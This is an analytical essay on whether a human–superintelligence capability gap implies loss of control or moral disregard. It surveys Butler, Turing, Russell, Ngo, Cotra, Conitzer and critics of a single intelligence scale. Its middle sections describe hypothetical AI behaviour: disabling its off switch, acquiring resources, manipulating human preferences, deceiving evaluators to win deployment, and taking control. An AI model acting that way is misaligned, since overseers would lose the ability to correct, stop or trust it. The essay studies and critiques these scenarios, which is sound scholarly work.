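# Whether a Capability Gap Between Humans and Superintelligent AI Implies Loss of Control or Moral Disregard

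## The argument from a capability gap and the terms it uses

A capability gap is a large difference in what two parties can achieve by thinking. Humans can achieve far more by thinking than gorillas or ants can, and those animals have almost no say in what humans do to them. The argument from a capability gap holds that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems one day exceed human abilities by a similar margin, humans will lose their say in the same way, and human interests will matter little to the systems in charge.

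The comparison is quick to state and combines several separate claims. Written out, they are:

- (1) All minds have a place on one scale that runs from less to more intelligent.
- (2) AI systems will stand far above humans on that scale.
- (3a) When one party is far more intelligent than another, it controls the other.
- (3b) The far more intelligent party also disregards the other's interests, or owes them little.
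- Conclusion: humans will lose control of their future, and their interests will cease to count.

Steps 1 and 2 together establish the gap. Steps 3a and 3b draw different consequences from it, and one can accept either without the other, since an AI could control humans and still treat them kindly. Critics who regard intelligence as a bundle of separate skills dispute step 1. Step 2 is mostly a forecast, and people who disagree about the other steps often grant it for the sake of argument. Critics who think power depends on much besides thinking dispute step 3a.

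Step 3b conflates a prediction about how a superior AI would behave with a moral claim about what it would owe others. People dispute the prediction when they argue about whether such a system would care about weaker beings, and the moral claim when they argue about whether greater ability brings a higher moral rank or a right to rule.

### From Butler to Vinge

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that humans would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He argued that people were building their own successor in "the supremacy of the earth". Machines, he wrote, had developed far faster than animals and plants. Human choices among designs took the place of natural selection, and inventors kept adding a self-regulating power that would one day serve machines as intellect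 serves people.

Butler therefore accepted a version of step 3a but not step 3b. He expected the machines to be good masters because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. This is weak reassurance, because his examples of well-treated animals include the cattle and sheep that people eat, and he allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without help, which would remove their reason for kindness. The letter, which is at least half satire, ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

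The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. He thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler developed from his letter. Turing gave no steps between greater ability and control beyond the word "therefore", and most of the later dispute about step 3a concerns those missing steps.

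I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect a very large gap. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore accepted step 2 in a strong form but made human control depend on the machine's disposition, which is distinct from its intelligence. He was also somewhat optimistic about such a machine, and opened the article by claiming that human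 survival depended on building one early.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did not share this optimism. In his 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought Good had recognized the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, and he asked his readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. His essay contains the whole argument, including the suggestion in step 3b that the gap determines how the weaker party will fare.

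### What "implies" can mean

The claim that the gap implies loss of control or disregard may be a claim of logical necessity. It would then mean that a far more intelligent party must control or disregard a less intelligent one, and a single coherent counterexample would refute it. Suppose a system surpassed humans at everything and its only aim was to carry out the instructions of a human council. Perhaps nobody could build it, but the description is coherent, and the system would be far more intelligent than the council without ruling it. Good's docile machine is another such case.

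The claim about likelihood is that a large gap makes loss of control or disregard highly probable, given how people actually build AI systems and what goals those systems are likely to have. This claim is harder to dismiss because an imaginable exception does not refute it. The relevant questions are how often the more capable party prevails, under what conditions, and how it then treats the weaker one. Evidence from animals, human societies and existing AI systems can help answer them.

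Some people mean, or come to mean, that the more intelligent party is *entitled* to rule, or has no duty to consider the interests of less intelligent beings. No record of who dominated whom could establish this, just as a burglar's skill at defeating locks doesn't make him the owner of the house. Someone can also deny that a superintelligent AI would have any right to rule and still be nearly certain that it would rule.

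### Superintelligence, alignment and moral standing

Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because the comparison is made separately in each domain, a system could meet this definition even if no single number measured intelligence. The failure of step 1 would therefore not by itself show that superintelligence is impossible.

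Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what the people it serves want. In principle, it is independent of the capability gap. A weak system can be badly aligned, like a chatbot that flatters users who want honest advice, and an extremely capable system can aim at exactly what its users want. Much of the debate among AI risk researchers is about whether anyone can reliably build a system that is both extremely capable and well aligned.

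A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, and standing may come in degrees. Moral disregard means acting as if another's interests had little or no weight. A being can have full moral standing and still be disregarded, as when slaveholders disregarded people whose standing was equal to their own. So even if a superintelligent AI would disregard humans, that would not lower their moral standing, and an argument that humans have full standing does not show how the AI would behave.

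### Control and its loss

Writers on AI risk often use the word "control" without defining it, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define being in control as being able to "set and get goals", which means choosing goals that are plausibly within reach and then reaching them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. The definition excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning a fair lottery. The party in control may be one person, a company, a scattered research community or humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues also allow it to be an AI system, conscious or not, if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

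They list four requirements. To see how these fit together, suppose that the people of a riverside town want to stay dry.

- They must be able to set that goal, and to reset it if circumstances change, for instance if the river shifts its course.
- They need a working control loop, which means that they sense the water level, decide what to do and intervene, again and again.
- They need requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arrive. Sandbags that hold back one metre of water are no use against three.
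- The goals of the different parts of the operation must be sufficiently aligned. If the engineers earn a bonus for spending less on pumps, their goal has come apart from the town's.

(Alignment here covers people and departments as well as AI systems, so it is a wider notion than the one defined above.)

AI can undermine each requirement without being superintelligent, and Chin and colleagues give mostly mundane examples. Recommendation systems radicalise some users, replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. Curated feeds distort how people perceive the world. Courts face more AI-generated fake evidence than they can process. An airline's chatbot offered discounts that company policy did not allow.

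Several of these cases also illustrate the distinction that matters most for the capability-gap argument, which Chin and colleagues draw between losing control of an AI system and losing control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Much of the literature uses "loss of control" for the first, meaning that an AI system acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot stop or redirect it. Courts can lose control of the evidence before them even if no AI system has escaped oversight. People might also keep control of the things they value without directly controlling the AI systems around them. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume losing control of AI leads to losing control of everything else, without explaining how.

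So even if the argument's proponents show that humans could not switch off or redirect a superintelligent system, they still need to show that humans would then be unable to set and achieve their own goals. The definition also explains why Butler's comfortable servitude counts as loss of control. Humans under his machines would be well fed, perhaps better off than before, and would get much of what they wanted. But the machines would decide the purpose of the arrangement, and humans could no longer choose the goals that shape their lives. Butler thus describes a loss of control without moral disregard, which shows that the two are different misfortunes.

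Under Chin and colleagues' broad definition, what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on context, and control is relative to who has it and at what level. By that standard, people have been losing some control to AI for years. A flooded court docket is poor evidence for the capability-gap argument's much more drastic conclusion, that humans can no longer set and achieve their *important* goals because of what AI systems do.

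### How often people make the argument

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) give a rough count of how often the argument appears in public debate. They analysed 463 episodes, from 2018 to April 2025, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently turned each guest's remarks into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, adding unstated premises where the reasoning needed them, and a third model reconciled their output. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of the 82 that concerned existential risk (human extinction and comparable catastrophes), 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral.

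The supplementary tables to a September 2026 revision sort a larger set of chains by the mechanism each describes. One entry is close to the capability-gap argument: AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. The tables list six chains from four speakers under this mechanism. The pessimistic entries on existential risk total 115 chains, so the argument in this bare form accounts for about one in twenty of them.

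The most common pessimistic mechanism, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, also involves a vastly more capable AI, but one that pursues goals at odds with human welfare. Most guests who feared superintelligence did not argue from the capability gap alone. Butler's theme of machines as the successor species appears in seven chains from six speakers.

Most of the optimists' replies address steps 3a and 3b. Five speakers, in six chains, trace the urge to dominate to natural selection, which AI systems have not undergone. Three speakers, in one chain each, treat intelligence and autonomy as separable, so that a highly intelligent system could remain a tool. One guest argues that beings with astronomically different abilities would have no interests in conflict, so a wide enough gap would make humans safer.

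These numbers count what guests chose to say on one programme, and Truong and colleagues did not judge whether the arguments were sound. The sorting also depends on the models. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted chains, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. But a chain classified under misaligned goals may still rely heavily on the capability gap.

In the earlier set of 82 conclusions, Truong and colleagues also paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted. Among the 1,072 pairs that truly disagreed, that premise was a claim about cause and effect in 37 per cent of cases, a forecast in 27 per cent and a definition in 17 per cent. Definitions made up under 4 per cent of the premises, so they were disproportionately often the first point of conflict. This is some reason to agree on what "control" means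 before arguing about who will have it.

A moral premise was the root in only about 1 per cent. That figure needs caution because speakers left more than nine in ten of their moral premises unstated, and the models supplied them. If a model attributes to every speaker the belief that human extinction is bad, its output will show little moral disagreement. Still, the supplementary tables contain hardly anything on whether a superior AI would be entitled to push humans aside. The nearest entry is one chain from a speaker who thought extinction by AI less bad than extinction by a biological catastrophe, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and do something interesting with the universe.

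## The case that a large gap means humans lose control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the best-known version of the comparison with animals in *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one that humans choose to allow them. Russell's *gorilla problem* is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines much more intelligent than they are.

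Russell did not think the comparison answered that question. The comparison makes people uneasy, and it is logically possible that superintelligent machines would subjugate or eliminate humanity. But if that were all anyone knew, he argued, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of general-purpose, human-level AI. He disliked a ban because it would give up enormous benefits. He also thought it would be hard to enforce, since much of the progress happens on whiteboards around the world and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. So he looked for the reason more capable AI might be harmful, and found it in the goals people give machines.

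The gorillas' history shows that a species can lose its say over its own future to a more intelligent one, even when it is physically stronger. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is with AI, because it is a single case and gorillas and humans differed in many ways besides intelligence. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo points out that humans owed their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and that an AI system might lack such a drive. The gorillas' ancestors also had no influence over what humans would want, and they could not test early humans or stop their development. Joe Carlsmith considers the species comparison the most succinct argument for AI risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He also points out that although people often compare AI to arriving aliens, we get to build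 these aliens. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's broader claim, that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, would need support from many more cases than this one.

### From a comparison to an argument

Ngo tried to turn the comparison into an argument with explicit premises. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which is how they came to control the world to a greater extent than any other species. AI systems will eventually be better at those same tasks. If they do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, so Ngo calls this the *second species argument*. He claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of the following:

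- People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human goals.
- The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Only the first premise is about the capability gap. Ngo was most confident in that premise, then that the AIs would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours, and least confident that they would have large-scale goals. He judged each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones in the argument held. Someone who gave each of the four premises a probability of 80 per cent on the same basis would put the probability that all four hold at about 41 per cent.

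Ngo also made the final premise depend on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them, and how well humans cooperate. One society might therefore lose control while another with equally intelligent systems keeps it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated control as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who needs a manager to act in the owner's interests. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the remedies he considered. Some limit what the system can do, for example by isolating it, running it on inferior hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. Others try to shape its goals. Bostrom was pessimistic because he thought well-meant safeguards could easily backfire. A system that depends on humans for its reward may not trust them to deliver it. An isolated system needs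 some channel of communication to be useful, and even a narrow one may be dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a far more confident conclusion in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). Their thesis, as Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so they do not claim that a gap must logically lead to disaster. According to Steven Adler's review, they think humanity could solve alignment with enough trial and error, as it has solved other scientific problems. But they fear that the first serious failure with superintelligence would also be the last. A review in Lawfare objects that they do not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

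That objection concerns the step from greater intelligence to control, which people can argue for in different ways. An AI system might defeat human attempts to stop it. People might hand over their decisions because the system makes better ones. Or they might be unable to judge or instruct something they do not understand. Of these, only the first always requires an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones.

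### Out-planning the people who object

Russell's explanation starts with a badly chosen goal, one that leaves out something important that the system then has no reason to take into account. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then starved. In Russell's modern version, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the whole medical literature within hours, and within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

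Turing had suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would prevent this. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The machine has a goal, and its way of pursuing that goal conflicts with what people want.
2. It understands that it will fail if someone switches it off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Disabling the off switch therefore becomes a means of fetching the coffee, even if the machine has no instinct for self-preservation.
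3. Money, computing power and knowledge help with almost any goal, so the machine tries to acquire those as well.
4. It models human decision-making well enough to anticipate what its opponents will do, and prepares for it.
5. The machine gets what it wants, and the people do not.

Humans could lose control without any use of force. Russell distinguishes two ways of changing what people do. One is to change their circumstances, for instance by paying them or pointing a gun at them, which is expensive and difficult for a computer. The other is to change what they expect and want, which is much easier for a machine that talks to them for hours a day and controls much of the information they see. A system meant to reduce energy use might persuade people to have fewer children. They might get exactly the families they wanted, but the machine would have set that goal. By Chin and colleagues' definition,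 they would have lost control without noticing a conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity in an open conflict as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. The comparison answers the common demand that anyone who predicts defeat explain exactly how it would happen. A grandmaster facing a strong program can be confident that she will lose without knowing which move will beat her. However, chess players start with equal pieces and follow fixed rules. An AI system that runs on electricity and chips produced by humans may start from a much worse position, and chess results do not show how much of a disadvantage better planning can overcome.

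The sequence also fails if the machine's goals do not conflict with human ones. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, makes such a conflict possible but does not show that it is likely. Russell expects a conflict, drawing on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had concluded by 1960 that people cannot define their true purposes completely and correctly. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore more deferential. A machine uncertain about its objective has a reason to let people stop it, since it may be pursuing the wrong one. If this worked, the machine would leave its off switch alone however large the capability gap.

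### Handing over the decisions

People could also give up control voluntarily. AI Impacts (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, sets out the reasoning in five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give them most decisions in areas where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because their superior decision-making will let them manipulate situations.
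4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts opens with the example of driving, where having a human at the wheel may soon be a disadvantage. Russell describes a longer sequence at airlines. Computers first helped to draw up flight schedules, then took over crew allocation, seat booking and routine maintenance. Now they are taking over the response to disruption by rerouting planes, rescheduling staff and rebooking passengers. Each change benefited the airline and its customers, and none required deceiving or defeating anyone.

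AI Impacts notes that a system that is cheaper or faster than people could have the same effect as one that thinks better than they do. If a system's decisions were only as good as a human manager's but came at a thousandth of the cost, a company would still have a strong reason to use it.

Step 3 belongs with out-planning, since it describes systems that make decisions nobody delegated to them. The other steps describe a peaceful transfer of control in which no AI system resists or tricks anyone.

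AI Impacts itself offers the counterargument that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software that is far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app no longer chooses the route but still chooses the destination. The counterargument is an objection to step 4, and it fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which does not depend on how many decisions people make for themselves.

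Someone who defends step 4 therefore has to explain why handing over *most* decisions would be different. One possible reason is that people may stop understanding the system as a whole. Russell worries that airline staff could end up supplying information and fixing bugs for a system that none of them understands in any depth. He points to a computer failure on 3 April 2018 that significantly delayed or cancelled 15,000 flights in Europe, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars on the New York Stock Exchange in a few minutes. These examples show how dependent people have become on such systems, but they are weaker evidence that people have lost control, since the exchange was still able to shut down trading and did so.

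A better reason is that AI systems would make different kinds of decisions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes, described a world in which machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. In that world, the systems would choose many of the goals as well as how to reach them. We can learn little about that situation from existing software, because people have so far kept most choices about goals for themselves.

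People can lose control by delegating decisions to AI systems, even if every system is perfectly obedient. Suppose each company's AI does exactly what that company asks. All the companies might prefer to slow down and return some decisions to people, but any company that did so alone would lose business to the rest. If the systems serve people well, as Butler expected his machines to do, the future could be pleasant even though humans no longer direct it. Conflicting goals matter more at step 5.

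### Choosing managers at the age of eight

Delegation would be less worrying if people could tell which systems deserved their trust. In a 2023 analogy that AI Impacts quotes, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and needs an adult to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply because the prize is so large. The boy can hold interviews, arrange work trials and read references, but an applicant who intends to rob him can do well on all of these. Without adult allies, he will find it very hard to tell which applicants have his interests at heart.

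Cotra describes people who train systems much smarter than themselves. They reward a system based on what they understand of its behavior. A system that aims to help them will behave well when examined, but so will a system with other aims if it has learned what its examiners look for. As the work becomes harder for people to check, the two systems become harder to tell apart, and training could then reward both equally.

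The boy comes to harm only if some of the applicants have bad intentions. If they were all honest, he could choose at random and be well looked after, but his safety would still depend on luck, which Chin and colleagues do not count as control. So the boy's poor judgement alone is enough to weaken his control, and the applicants' bad goals turn that into a disaster.

Much depends on Cotra's condition that the boy has no adult allies. Real heirs have guardians, auditors and courts. People who train advanced AI might have an equivalent, such as weaker systems that they already have good reason to trust and can use to check the stronger ones. They also shape the candidates, whereas the boy has to choose among finished adults. But the boy has the advantage that he will grow up and eventually be able to read the accounts.

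AI Impacts also quotes a scenario from Ngo that combines this problem with delegation. In it, AI systems deceive people into believing that they are safe to deploy widely, and people then give them increasingly important tasks. Eventually the systems effectively control large corporations, so they already hold much of what they would otherwise have had to win in a conflict.

### Ants with willing humans

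*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* is a chapter by Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, for a 2026 collection. He assumes that a superintelligent AI is willing to follow instructions and that people can achieve whatever form of alignment they choose, then asks whether any available form would be satisfactory.

No human can give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of, so he imagines that ants were once able to align humans with their interests, and presents the results as short memoirs by the humans. Alignment here means that the humans do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. Doing whatever the humans thought best for ants would not be enough, because the ants would then have no control over what happened.

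In the first memoir, the humans have learned to build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears, and this work gives them deep satisfaction. When ants start to die in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. They have never studied infectious disease, because their alignment covered only the tasks that ants could understand.

The humans in the second memoir are free to act on their own initiative and want the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside ant colonies and spear them as fast as they can. Now and then an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. This differs from many similar stories about AI risk, in which people could easily have foreseen the problem.

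In the fifth memoir, the rules are meant to prevent such surprises. The humans may study whatever they like, but they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They discover that a fungus is killing the ants, and they steer infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal drug would work much better, but ants could not understand it, so the rules forbid it and many colonies collapse.

By the seventh and last memoir, the humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what the ants *would* want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the council decides that the ants would probably like to send a few ants travelling at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. The humans cannot ask the ants whether this is right. Conitzer doubts that the question even has an answer, since ants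 that could understand it would be very different creatures. He connects this memoir with the approach Russell favours, in which an AI system is uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from human behaviour.

Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. If the ants limit the humans to ideas that ants can understand, they lose most of the help humans could give, but without the limit they can no longer judge what the humans are doing. None of this depends on ill will, although the anteater farms do result from a badly chosen reward.

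But not every memoir describes a loss of control. The ants with the bridge-builders get what they can ask for, and without humans, disease would presumably have killed them. They have missed an enormous opportunity, but they have no less say over their lives than before. Only the Council clearly takes over the choice of goals, and it does so with good intentions. Conitzer allows that people might settle for one of the more limited arrangements, if they admit what they are giving up.

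His conclusion also requires a gap so large that no amount of explanation would help. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly have something smaller in mind. They may expect AI systems to be only somewhat more capable than the most talented humans, so that people could still contribute to decisions with a lot of effort. They may be thinking of systems that are vastly superior in speed, scale or engineering but inferior in other ways. Or they may be worried about systems that imitate people very well without much understanding. He thinks current alignment research may be well suited to dangers like these.

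Conitzer doubts that there is so little room above human intelligence, partly because humans appeared so recently. He also sees a hint of our limits in quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. But that struggle is weak evidence for a gap like the one between ants and humans. Physicists can still calculate with quantum theory, test its predictions and explain to each other what puzzles them, while an ant can do nothing comparable with a fungus. Whether humans would be in the position of Conitzer's ants depends on whether a superintelligent AI would have important options that people could not learn to assess even indirectly.

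### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. Their 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* relies on the *halting problem*, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

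To contain a machine, in the paper's sense, is to stop it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and to let it act otherwise. That requires a checker which can examine any program, together with its input, and always report correctly whether running it would cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues show that such a checker cannot exist:

1. Take any program, and run it in isolation so that it cannot harm anyone.
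2. Add an instruction to harm humans as soon as that program stops.
3. The combined program harms humans if, and only if, the original program stops.
4. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that at least one of its possible operations harms humans. Neither assumption requires the machine to be intelligent. An ordinary laptop with access to a hospital's power supply would satisfy both, if we ignore its memory limits. The paper even quotes Turing's remark that a person who has writing materials and follows rules strictly is "in effect a universal machine".

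So the undecidability does not depend on a capability gap, and it would hold for machines far less intelligent than people. The paper also gives the example of a very simple abstract machine, with only five working states, whose behaviour is hard to predict. It runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that ordinary software has the same limitation. People use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening one will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war.

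The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer about *every* program. Engineers can still prove that particular programs are safe, as they do in areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques work only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as input. Even then, a cautious operator could block every action she could not prove harmless. This would not count as containment in the paper's sense, because it would also stop many harmless actions. It could make the system much less useful, but computability theory does not rule it out.

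Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger point when they say it is "not obvious" that everyday confidence in software would carry over to a superintelligence. A superintelligent system with conflicting goals might search for the one case its testers overlooked, which phone apps do not do. That is a good reason for caution, but it depends on the system's ability to out-plan people, not on the halting problem.

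## The objection that intelligence is not a single scale

The case for loss of control assumes that AI systems could be far more intelligent than humans, as humans are far more intelligent than gorillas. This comparison depends on the single scale of intelligence in Step 1 of the argument, and critics deny that such a scale exists. They argue that minds differ in too many ways to be ranked in a single order, so "far more intelligent than humans" is vague or even meaningless.

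### The line from mouse to Einstein

These critics attack a picture that Yudkowsky drew in *My Childhood Role Model*, which contrasts two horizontal lines. One runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how the range of intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other people. The other starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further on, and then continues to the right. He reasons that the two humans have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic tweaks at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be way off on the right.

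Bostrom gave a spoken version in a TED talk, excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He described AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of work, that of a chimpanzee after many more, and that of the village idiot later still. He said that "the train doesn't stop at humanville station" and that AI would pass the physicist Ed Witten a few moments after reaching the village idiot's level.

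The picture combines two claims: there is a lot of room above humans, and the human range is so narrow that AI will pass through it quickly. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets out the reasoning for the second claim and calls it only "superficially plausible". Its weakness is that similar designs need not have similar abilities. Breaking one connection in a computer barely changes its design, but the computer may then do nothing at all. Yudkowsky measures the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "in the space of brain designs", which doesn't measure the difference in their abilities. But the argument for loss of control requires only the first claim.

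### Kelly, Pinker and Mitchell against the line

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He objects that Bostrom graphs intelligence like loudness, from a small animal at the quiet end to a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine intelligence rising off the chart. Kelly compares this to the old "ladder" of evolution, which rises from fish to reptiles, mammals and finally humans. He considers bacteria as highly evolved as people because every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

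He then asks his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions but doubts that any one system will do everything better, because engineers always have to trade one kind of performance against another.

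The comparison with evolution supports the objection less than it seems to. Moles and hawks have equally long ancestries, but hawks see far better. And even if nobody can rank a parrot against a dolphin in intelligence, it may still be possible to rank either of them against a clam.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy may be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but fail under college rules. Pinker infers from this definition that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". On this view, engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose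 superintelligence.

Pinker's objection faces a difficulty because he also defends the general factor in human test scores, the statistical dimension that best summarises performance on many different tests. The writer Sarah Constantin asked why this factor should not remain meaningful some way beyond the human maximum. Pinker replies, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, that it measures differences among humans, within the restricted range they occupy. He compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or how to create a superathlete. He adds that if extremely high scores on IQ subtests were enough, superintelligence would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

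Pinker's answer leaves open whether AI systems that score higher on one task tend to score higher on others, a question for statistical studies. Melanie Mitchell, who works on AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that being good at one skill predicts being good at others in machines as it does in people. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records a talk in which she listed fallacies about AI progress, including the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence is on a continuum with a human's. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she applies this point to language models. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they sometimes fail at arithmetic problems for children.

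One of Mitchell's examples concerns a boy named Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the answer. After this and similar changes to other problems, all the models they tested did substantially worse. She also warns against giving AI systems exams written for people, because the writers of those exams assume that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

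Individual blunders are poor evidence of a permanent limit, because they tend to disappear. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* opens with an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a text of exactly 269 words and produced 401. According to one reply, OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, got the number right. A defender of the post answered that the sharp boundaries between what models can and cannot do matter more than any one failure, and make it so difficult to compare models with humans on one line. That answer holds even if a particular blunder disappears, as long as new ones keep appearing alongside new successes.

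### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the objection. They argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model. A graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and intelligence can't be that quantity unless it has a linear ordering.

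They criticise the idea of "human-level" intelligence on three grounds.

- It shifts. People treated mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers achieved it.
- It is vague. Nobody knows how to weigh one collection of strengths and weaknesses against another.
- It is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they spell badly, and it isn't obvious why humans should be the standard. People learn languages easily and reason about abstract propositions with difficulty, so a test designed by people may give too much credit for the things they happen to find easy.

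A single property of minds that underlay performance on every kind of task would help solve these problems, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Yet a definition of intelligence that left out vision would exclude much of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

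Their own definition, which is close to Pinker's, is that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Humans do well only within a narrow range. In the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in interstellar space, almost all our plans would fail immediately. We would also do badly by a dolphin's standards, which would include echolocation.

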